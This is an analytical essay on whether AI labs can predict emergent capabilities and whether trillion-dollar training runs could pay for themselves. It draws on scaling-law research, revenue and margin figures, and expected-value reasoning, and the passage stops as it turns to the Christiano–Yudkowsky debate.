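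A good argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that in many practical settings, the measure people care about is itself discontinuous, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). An invoice total with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a customer who pays for correct invoices won't pay 80% of the price for it. Changing the scoring method makes the curve smoother, but it doesn't make the incorrect work more useful.

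Both arguments can be right, because one is about the model's underlying progress and the other is about its value. A lab that has reached $10 billion runs has a sign that an ability is coming if partial credit is rising while the score stays flat. If partial credit is flat too, the lab has no such sign and would have to believe in a jump that finer scoring can't detect.

Some evidence suggests that such jumps exist. Snell and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability the models gave to the right answer. They still found a point below which scores did not improve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the variety and length of the words that small models produce. Such changes in tiny models' output are very different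 from a commercially useful skill appearing at $1 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes sudden emergence as contested.

### Thresholds in loss

Compute may be the wrong measure for thresholds, since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets.

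Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they scored the exams with two continuous measures. One of these, the Brier score, measures the error in a model's probabilities. It improved a little earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

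*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment. Models of several sizes learned to recall sequences they had seen earlier. All but the smallest acquired one part of this skill at about the same loss.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du's text and way of splitting it into tokens, so another lab can't use it to predict its own models' abilities from their losses. But if thresholds do depend on loss, the hundredfold increase from $10 billion to $1 trillion covers only a small range of them, because it lowers the loss by just 0.019 on the curve that Gundlach and colleagues use. The step from roughly GPT-3's compute to PaLM's, which was enough for Word in Context, lowers the loss by about 0.07 on the same curve, more than three times as much.

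Nobody has shown that capability thresholds are spread evenly along the loss curve. If they are, we should expect fewer of them in the later stretch. But the hardest abilities might cluster near the lowest achievable loss, since the last errors to disappear may be the ones that take the most understanding to avoid. In that case, even a 0.019 drop in loss could matter a great deal.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

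Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict a threshold using only models that had not crossed it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, so weaker models can do it, and more examples raise that loss further. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of one small model on different numbers of examples, measured the threshold for each number, and extended the trend back to the case with no fine-tuning and just a few examples in the prompt.

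The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, to predict the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start scoring above chance. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would still work. On MMLU, it could make predictions for models trained with up to 4.3 times the compute of the remaining checkpoints. The limit was 3.9 times on the school mathematics problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

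A lab with $10 billion runs could look ahead by a factor of 4.3, to about $43 billion at constant prices. Even that is generous, because the loss curve is much flatter at that scale. Snell counted a prediction as a success if it was within 0.1 in loss, but on the Chinchilla curve loss falls by only 0.019 between $10 billion and $1 trillion. Losses measured on different text aren't strictly comparable, but a lab could hardly use a method with that margin of error to tell whether a threshold lay below $10 billion or above $1 trillion.

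Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems. The team predicted that a model of the same family would start to make progress at about 325 billion parameters, nearly five times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) seems to get much further. It uses scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three combined measures of ability, roughly general knowledge, reasoning and programming, explained about 97% of the variation in those scores. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and used the curves to predict how the rest would perform. For arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to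 a quarter of this because too many of the smaller models were already near perfect.

The curves predicted the larger models well on four tasks that Wei had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in advance and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Meta says it trained that model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 450 times the usual cutoff. A model that strong was probably near the top of the curve on such easy tasks, so it was a less demanding test than the factor of 450 suggests.

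A bigger limitation is that the formula needs the larger model's scores on other tests, which a lab doesn't have until it has trained the model. When Ruan and colleagues predicted from training compute alone, the errors were much larger, probably because developers get very different results from the same compute. Within one model family, compute tracks general ability closely, so a lab could try to predict the other scores first and feed them into the formula, but it would then be relying on two extrapolations in a row.

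Of the successful forecasts that Snell and colleagues mention, OpenAI's for GPT-4 spans the largest gap in compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, and Lohn later converted the curve from this forecast into dollars. However, the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, so OpenAI was forecasting how fast an existing ability would grow. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a method by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that forecasts up to about 20 times the compute, but the method predicts the loss on a different dataset rather than what the model will be able to do.

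| | What it predicts | Furthest reach in compute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | when a score leaves chance | 4.3 times (0.6 orders of magnitude) | known thresholds in small models |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | loss on other text | about 20 times (1.3 orders) | says nothing directly about abilities |
| Ruan and colleagues | scores on "emergent" tasks | about 450 times (2.7 orders) | needs the larger model's other scores |
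| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | success at programming | 1,000 times (3 orders) | the ability had already appeared |

To decide on a $1 trillion run, a lab would need to predict whether an ability that none of its models had shown would appear at a scale two orders of magnitude larger, and no method in the table does that.

Forecasts often fail even for abilities that models already show. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data on how performance at particular tasks depends on pretraining loss. The results closely fitted a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and small, apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge.

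*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives the most precise recent forecasts, but only of when an ability appears within a single training run. The experiment used 30 small models with identical settings and different random starting points. Each eventually learned to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after a second "A" when "A B" had appeared earlier. Before that, each model developed an internal component that retrieves information from the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The gap between the two events was typically about 15% of the training run.

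This method works only when researchers already know what the early sign looks like. In an artificial language designed to make the simple version of the rule fail, that version gave a false alarm for all ten models that could not acquire the ability, while a stricter version gave none. The warning also comes partway through training. A similar warning for large models might help a lab decide whether to finish a $1 trillion run, but only after the lab had built the system and started training.

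### Long tasks and small errors

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because the job is long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply to the steps of a long job the all-or-nothing arithmetic that Fogelson and colleagues use for tokens. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. The length of job that the model completes half the time is then:

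H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.5% that length is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Accuracy on single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, while the jobs the model could finish became ten times longer. On a job of 500 steps, the three models would succeed 0.7%, 8% and 61% of the time, which on a graph would look very much like a threshold.

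This is a serious objection to calling off larger runs because short benchmarks have flattened. But the formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. If errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss, which is only a guess, the increase would halve them. The model's success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, doubling the length of the jobs it can complete. Raising that rate from 99% to 99.9% through scale alone would take about three million times the compute. METR, an institute that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months on software tasks, through larger runs, better methods and everything else combined. By comparison, spending another $990 billion for one more doubling is poor value.

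Real models don't make independent errors, as Sinha and colleagues found when they tested open models on a very simple task. Each model got a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time after 15 turns. If its errors were independent, that would imply a success rate of only about 95.5% per step, much lower than its rate on the first step.

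Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to track. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the history of the exchange to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its own earlier answers, the more new ones it made. Making the model bigger didn't fix this. Models with over 200 billion parameters mostly coped with the length when the history was free of errors, but past mistakes still led them to make more.

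RL that trained models to reason before answering did help. The Qwen3 models with this training stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, reached 2,176 steps at a success rate of at least 80%. Someone who had seen only the direct answers might have concluded that long tasks required a far larger model.

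Dependence between errors can also help the model. Someone who adds up a column twice will catch some mistakes, and a programmer can run the code and fix what breaks. The formula assumes no such corrections, so it can underestimate how long a job a careful model can finish. Sinha's test also leaves out much of real work, since it provides the plan and all the knowledge needed, every step is equally easy, and there is only one right way to proceed. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

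Larger models did last longer within each family, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. A lab whose scores on short benchmarks have plateaued can check for this effect cheaply by giving long jobs to the models it already has. If the model from a $10 billion run can complete longer jobs than the model from a $1 billion run, benchmark scores have plateaued but usefulness hasn't. If both models complete jobs of about the same length, compounding doesn't justify a larger run.

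### Thresholds move

Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability first appears isn't a fixed property of that ability. Better data alone can lower it. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, and found that the second began to score above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss, measured on the same text. The first OpenLLaMA models to score above chance on MMLU had used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. These two numbers don't mark exactly the same point on the curve, but Du and colleagues mention a more direct comparison in which Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

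Later stages of training can have the same effect. In one of Wei's examples, a method of teaching models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less and helped only at about 10²³ FLOP. Shortly afterwards, another team produced the same behaviour in much smaller models with a different design. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent evidence that training after pretraining often brings out a model's latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. Labs may therefore be able to get some abilities that seem to need a larger run by improving the later training of an existing model.

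At the rates of progress used earlier, a threshold that takes a $1 trillion run to reach today would therefore be within reach of a $10 billion run in a little over three years. Those rates are averages and may not apply to a particular ability. If an ability depended on the sheer size of the model, the cost of reaching its threshold might fall much less.

No published result places the threshold for any specific capability between a $10 billion run and a $1 trillion run. The highest threshold in Wei's list, for Word in Context, is about 1/20,000 of the compute that $10 billion would buy at the prices Nesov expects in 2028. The lowest is about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where writing out intermediate steps began to help models with eight-digit addition. New abilities appeared at many points across those four orders of magnitude, so it wouldn't be surprising if another appeared above $10 billion, but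 nobody can yet say which ability it would be or what it would cost to reach.

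## When does a larger run pay for itself?

If a lab knows exactly what a larger run would deliver, the run is an ordinary investment rather than a gamble on a breakthrough that its smaller models give no sign of. It pays off if the better model brings in enough extra revenue, after the cost of serving customers, to cover the training bill before something better replaces it. The lab therefore has to work out how much more customers would pay for a somewhat better model.

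### The most profitable size

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model this choice for a single company with no competitors. The company picks three numbers: the size of its model in parameters (n), the number of tokens it trains on (d) and the number of tokens it sells (t). The first two determine the model's quality:

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

Quality is the smaller of the two terms, so raising it takes both more parameters and more text. The constants a and b measure how efficient the company's methods are. Hao and Merrill set both exponents at about 0.3. A run with 100 times the compute would use ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which doubles q. That fits the Chinchilla law, under which the same increase roughly halves the reducible loss.

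Each customer has a minimum quality, below which the model is no use to them. A better model passes more of these minimums, so the company can charge more:

price per token = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here ω converts quality into money, and δ is how far the price must drop to sell one more token. The function f(q) depends on γ, a number that describes how customers' minimums are spread. At γ = −1, the minimums are spread evenly, and doubling the quality roughly doubles the most that anyone would pay. At γ = 0, f is the natural logarithm of q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. When γ is above zero, f levels off at a ceiling, which represents a plateau in revenue in this model.

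If a dollar buys E operations, training costs 6nd/E and serving customers costs 2nt/E. Profit is revenue minus both. It peaks at the size where making the model slightly larger adds as much to the training bill as it brings in:

t × (rise in price per token − rise in serving cost per token) = rise in training cost

Hao and Merrill don't solve this exactly, but a rough solution is easy if serving costs are small enough to ignore. If the top price rises by x% when the model and its training text both grow by 1%, the best training bill is x times the model's revenue. At γ = −1, x is about 0.3, so a $1 trillion run would be the right size only for a model that earned about $3.3 trillion. At γ = 0, x shrinks as quality improves. It is 0.13 for a model ten times better than the worst one anybody would pay for, and that model would have to earn $7.7 trillion for a $1 trillion run to be the right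 size. Serving costs raise both revenue figures. A lab could spend more than the best amount and still make money overall, but it would lose money on the last part of the run.

### Are runs already growing too fast?

Hao and Merrill use the model to judge the current pace of scaling. They take Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, operations per dollar 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and calculate how fast training spending can grow without exceeding the profitable level. The limit is 7.59-fold a year at γ = −1 and 4.11-fold at their default of γ = 0. They conclude that runs are growing faster than is profitable unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that demand hardly diminishes as quality improves. If hardware stops improving, the limits drop to 4.66 and 3, and fivefold growth is too fast in every case they consider.

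The conclusion about today's growth mixes units, because the limits apply to dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. When each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations every year, fivefold growth in compute takes only about 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is below even the stricter limit. The result for stalled hardware still holds, because spending and compute then grow at the same rate, but it holds only narrowly in the most permissive case. Replacing α = 0.3 with Hoffmann's 0.34 raises the limit in that case to about 5.3, which would allow fivefold growth. At γ = 0 the limit stays at 3 whatever the value of α.

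A run that stays under a limit may still be unprofitable, because the limits are only upper bounds and Hao and Merrill suspect that tighter ones exist. The limits also don't show whether $10 billion is already too much, because that depends on ω and δ, which nobody has measured.

In this model, the case for a larger run is weaker for a lab that has run out of text. If its training data, d, is fixed, so is the best model size, and better chips only make the same run cheaper. If compute per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the amount the lab could profitably spend on training would fall by 27% a year.

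The model's least realistic assumption is that the company has a monopoly. A company with rivals can charge only for what its AI does better than theirs, not for everything it does, so ignoring competition makes large runs look more profitable. The model also leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up research, and it treats demand as fixed even though businesses are still learning what to do with AI. These two omissions make large runs look less profitable than they may be.

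### The break-even sum

A simpler calculation, which doesn't require a theory of demand, is how much extra revenue a run must bring in to cover its cost. Extra revenue is revenue beyond what the lab would have earned by continuing to sell its existing models. If the lab keeps 35 cents of each extra dollar after serving customers, a $10 billion run must bring in about $29 billion of extra revenue over the model's useful life, and a $1 trillion run about $2.9 trillion.

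The extra revenue needed to justify a $10 billion run is large but within reach. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). OpenAI expected $35 billion for the whole year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, the two companies will take in about $85 billion in 2026. A $10 billion run would need to add about a third of that total, and a $1 trillion run would need to add about 34 times that total, or $2.9 trillion. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so $2.9 trillion is about 2.4% of a year's world output.

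OpenAI has told investors to expect its revenue to triple in 2027. If both companies' revenue tripled every year, the combined total would pass $2.9 trillion a little over three years after 2026. But that total would include revenue from all their models, and the run would pay for itself only if a single model brought in that much additional revenue.

The 35% margin is an illustrative low figure, and Anthropic's is now much higher. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's share-sale prospectus that the company kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, or 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier it had kept 12%. A margin that can rise so fast might also fall. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its total compute bill fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, according to the research firm Sacra, and the company attributed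 the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

A model's useful life matters as much as its margin. Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. The table shows how both assumptions change the result.

| Share of revenue kept | Extra revenue, $10 billion run | Extra revenue, $1 trillion run | $1 trillion run, yearly rate over six months | $1 trillion run, yearly rate over two years |
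|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $29 billion | $2.9 trillion | $5.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 66% | $15 billion | $1.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 85% | $12 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

Even with the best margin and a two-year life, the $1 trillion model would have to bring in extra revenue each year of about seven times the two companies' combined 2026 revenue to pay for itself. This estimate excludes interest, staff and the experiments behind a final run. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026), even though it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its models.

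When a lab has more demand than it can serve, a training run also costs it the sales it could have made with the same compute. Anthropic says that demand for its models exceeds the compute it has. Each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80, so at those prices, using $10 billion of compute to serve customers instead of training would bring in about $68 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because Anthropic would have to cut prices to sell that much more. A lab with idle machines would give up no sales, so it could reasonably train a model that a busier lab would not.

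### What the best model can charge

The extra revenue depends first on how much more buyers will pay for the best model than for the next best. List prices suggest this premium can be large, though not every frontier model commands it. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark, according to the newsletter Big Technology. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also a frontier model, was due to cost only $4 and $20 from December 2026, even after its price doubled, according to the developer Willison (2026).

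Muse Spark and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 differ much less in quality than in price. On an index of test scores in September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 66 at a cost of $3.69 per task, and a version of Muse Spark scored 61 at $0.55, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

A buyer might still choose the expensive model. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care about the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt times the number of attempts it takes. Suppose the cheap model succeeds 80% of the time and the expensive one 90%. At the prices above, a completed task costs $0.69 with the cheap model and $4.10 with the expensive one. If a person also has to check each attempt, at a cost of $50, the totals become $63 and $60, and the expensive model is cheaper overall. A small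 improvement is worth paying for when failure wastes something that costs far more than tokens, such as an engineer's time.

The investor Tunguz gives software architecture and security design as the clearest cases where the best model is worth its price. For many other tasks, it isn't. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna handled close to 12 trillion tokens in a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol handled about 1.8 trillion.

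Ramp, a company that handles business spending, has better evidence on what American firms buy. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September 2026, reports that frontier models' share of tokens had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. The average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, to 68 cents, and some businesses were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Big Technology reported the drop in frontier models' share as a shift in dollars, which would be worse for the labs, but Ramp was counting tokens.

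Frontier models have held up better in dollars than in tokens. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's own economist, reports that they took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Together with their 45% share of tokens, the September figure suggests that businesses were paying about two and a half times as much per token for frontier models as for others. This premium is healthy, though much smaller than list prices imply.

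Kharazian has been more worried about total spending, which rose only 1.65% in October while the average token price fell 21%. Customers used many more tokens but paid almost the same in total. He also finds that 1% of businesses provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but spending has recently grown fastest in customer service, where he expects cheaper and faster models to do well. Ramp's customers aren't a perfect sample of American business, and a few months of data can't show where prices will end up. For now, though, demand is growing mostly in work that doesn't need a better model.

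### How long the premium lasts

A lab can charge more for a new model at first. Anthropic's average price rose when it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's rose when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that both later drifted down. Rivals are usually close behind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 sixteen days later.

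PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. If extra revenue fades at the same rate, total extra revenue equals the yearly rate at launch times the half-life in years, divided by 0.69. To recover its cost at a 66% margin, a $1 trillion run would need to initially add revenue at $2.1 trillion a year if the half-life is six months, or $1.05 trillion a year if it is 12. PitchBook adds that switching costs last longer than benchmark leads, so revenue may fade more slowly.

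Rivals can also copy a better model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. This saves them more when the original run was larger. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Mint thinks they probably included other labs distilling its models. Any copiers among them therefore paid Anthropic at most about $2 billion in total, far less than it cost to develop the models they copied.

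Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) makes the best case that leading labs will keep their advantage. Morningstar expects distillation to let open models follow the frontier but not overtake it, and buyers to keep paying extra for the most capable models. Usage gives the labs data for improving their products, and better products attract more usage. Large labs also get discounts on compute and accumulate know-how about training. Morningstar puts margins on serving frontier models in the 80% range, and notes that the number of tokens sold has grown much faster than the price of a given level of ability has fallen.

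Anthropic's margins support much of this. Morningstar's claim that the company has already reached operating profitability is weaker, because for the first half of 2026 it holds only on an adjusted measure that excludes stock-based pay. A lasting advantage for the lab also doesn't guarantee a good return on a larger run. If customers stay because switching is inconvenient, they would stay without the $1 trillion model too, so their revenue isn't a return on that model. Morningstar's argument supports the larger run only where customers stay because the model keeps improving. Ramp's evidence suggests that switching is easy anyway. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian says businesses tell him that customers have more bargaining power in contract negotiations.

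The larger model would also cost more to serve, about ten times as much per token on Lohn's estimate. If serving now costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving the same tokens with the larger model would cost $1.50, and the lab would have to charge $2.35 for them to make the same profit. It could avoid this by using the large model to train smaller ones and selling those. The lab would then have to recover the cost of the run in the part of the market where prices are lowest, although usage is also growing fastest there.

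### When a small gain is worth a lot

A modest improvement can justify a huge training bill because the lab pays for training once but collects the premium on every token it sells. The quantity t in Hao and Merrill's condition accounts for this. Suppose a better model lets a lab charge 10% more without losing customers or raising its costs. On $100 billion of yearly revenue, that increase would pay for a $10 billion run in a year. For the same increase to pay for a $1 trillion run in a year, the lab would need $10 trillion of yearly revenue, about a twelfth of world output.

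Anthropic thinks the potential market is larger than that. It values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year, according to Cabot Wealth. Improving all of that work by 2.5% would be worth $1 trillion a year. But the lab would collect only part of the benefit. If it collected a tenth, the improvement would have to be 25% for the lab to earn $1 trillion a year. Cabot Wealth finds the case studies in Anthropic's prospectus impressive in software and life sciences but not elsewhere.

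Usage might grow enormously if AI agents worked around the clock without supervision, but they don't seem to be doing so yet. Freedom Bunker reports that Ramp's economists found Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. The economists take this as a sign that employees still start and supervise most of the work.

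A lab can also use its own model, and it faces no price competition for that use. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, rivals have no answers to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026.

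At present budgets, this still falls far short of $1 trillion. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use costs about $12 billion a year. If a better model made all of that work 50% more productive, that would be like having another $6 billion of compute a year. That would cover a $10 billion run in 20 months, but each year it would cover less than 1% of a $1 trillion run.

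Faster research could be worth far more than this if each improvement sped up the next, but it would also make waiting more attractive. If better models doubled the pace, so that algorithms became nine times more efficient each year, a $10 billion run would match today's $1 trillion run in less than two years instead of a little over three. The $1 trillion model would have to earn back its cost before then, or give its owner a research lead that others couldn't close. A lab on a plateau can check whether such a speedup is likely by measuring how much more its researchers achieve with the model from its $10 billion run than with the one from its $1 billion run.

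## Would a lab bet on a threshold that smaller runs have not reached?

If its $10 billion runs had stopped bringing clear gains, a lab could still justify a larger run as a gamble. It would be paying for a small chance at a capability so valuable that one success would make up for many failures. Nobody knows whether the threshold for such a capability lies between $10 billion and $1 trillion, so the decision depends on how likely the lab thinks that is and how much it expects the capability to be worth.

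People often judge a gamble by its expected value, which is the probability of winning times the size of the prize. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, the average amount a player would win per try over many tries. By this rule, a lab should pay for a run if its expected value is higher than its cost.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab has completed a $10 billion run and believes there is a 10% chance that a run costing up to 100 times as much would reach a capability worth $10 trillion to it. It can try runs of $32 billion, $100 billion, $316 billion and $1 trillion, and it thinks the threshold for that capability is equally likely to fall at each of them, so each run has a 2.5% chance of being the first to cross it. For simplicity, a run that fails earns nothing and prices stay the same.

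The first run costs $32 billion and has a 2.5% chance of producing $10 trillion, so its expected value is $250 billion. If it fails, the lab has ruled out one possibility, which makes each of the others slightly more likely.

| Run | Chance of success if earlier runs failed | Expected value | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | 2.50% | $250 billion | yes |
| $100 billion | 2.56% | $256 billion | yes |
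| $316 billion | 2.63% | $263 billion | no |
| $1 trillion | 2.70% | $270 billion | no |

The lab pays for the first two runs and stops at $100 billion, because the expected value barely changes from one run to the next while the cost more than triples.

For the lab to continue to $1 trillion, the last run would need a 10% chance of success by itself, so the lab would have to start out believing there was about a 31% chance of a threshold somewhere in the range. If it kept its original 10% estimate for a threshold, the prize would have to be about $37 trillion, nearly a third of a year's world output. A lab willing to skip the $316 billion run would need a starting estimate of about 24% or a prize of about $26 trillion.

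These costs cover only computing time. At Nesov's ratio of 15, the $1 trillion run needs $15 trillion of equipment, which is more than the prize. The lab can leave out most of the equipment's cost only if the equipment will earn back that cost through other work, which is harder if customers have stopped paying more for better models.

### Why climb in steps?

The lab could also jump straight to $1 trillion. That run would cross any threshold in the range, so it has a 10% chance of winning $10 trillion and an expected profit of zero. Climbing to $100 billion and then stopping has an expected profit of about $370 billion, which is higher because the lab can stop before the expensive runs.

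But small steps aren't always best. With the same numbers, going straight to $316 billion has an expected profit of $434 billion, more than going in steps. A failed $32 billion run rules out only the 2.5% chance that the threshold was below that size, so the lab learns little for its money. Steps become much more valuable if the lab can learn something from each run about the next one. If the $32 billion run also revealed whether there was a threshold anywhere in the range, the lab would give up immediately 90% of the time and otherwise keep going until it succeeded, for an expected profit of about $920 billion.

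Real runs fall somewhere in between, because a lab can look for early signs such as rising partial credit or success on longer jobs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a technical reason to scale up in steps: a lab needs to know how well its algorithm scales before it builds something much bigger. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, similarly says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab has to run experiments to get the method right before it bets on a large run.

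Economists study this kind of decision as a "real option", where the right to invest later is itself worth money. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, summarizes the standard result that a company should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before making an investment that can't be undone and has an uncertain payoff. It also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions is a real option only if the company has a credible right to continue, limited losses and a meaningful decision still to make.

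A lab might struggle to meet the last condition. New chip factories take years to build. A lab that wanted to start its $1 trillion run soon after its $100 billion run would therefore have to order much of the equipment before it saw the result, which would remove most of its option to stop.

### What a plateau does to the odds

The 10% in the example is the lab's estimate before accounting for the plateau. To update it, the lab should compare how likely flat results would be if a threshold lay ahead with how likely they would be without one.

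Suppose the lab had expected models to make visible partial progress as they approached the threshold. It might have put the chance of flat results at 20% if there was a threshold ahead and 80% if there wasn't (these numbers are invented too). Flat results are then four times as likely without a threshold, so the odds of a threshold fall from 1:9 to 1:36, and its probability falls from 10% to 2.7%. Either run now has an expected value of about $68 billion, which is enough to justify the $32 billion run but not the $100 billion one.

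If the theory had instead predicted flat results all the way to the threshold, those results would be equally likely whether or not the threshold existed, so the lab could keep its 10% estimate but not raise it. This holds only if the theory made that prediction before the runs. A lab that expected gains at $10 billion, didn't get them and then decided that the threshold must be a bit higher could say the same after every failure.

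A theory can also predict a plateau without predicting a jump after it. On CSET's curve for short programming problems, for example, the gains keep shrinking up to $1 trillion. Flattening results would have supported that curve, but they would also have been a reason to stop, because the curve has no jump. To justify the gamble, a lab needs a theory that predicted both the plateau and a jump at a particular scale. As we saw earlier, no existing method can do that across two orders of magnitude.

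Failed runs lower the odds further. In the table, the chance that there is a threshold anywhere in the remaining range falls from 10% to 2.7% as runs fail, even though the chance that the next run succeeds rises slightly after every failure, from 2.5% to 2.7%.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, has an optional setting in which investors start with beliefs about how much compute it takes to automate work and revise them as results come in. Epoch expects uncertainty about the returns to reduce investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut spending on scaling if it fails to bring in revenue.

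### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden payoffs

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how abruptly AI would become powerful. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expected both investment and capabilities to ramp up continuously.

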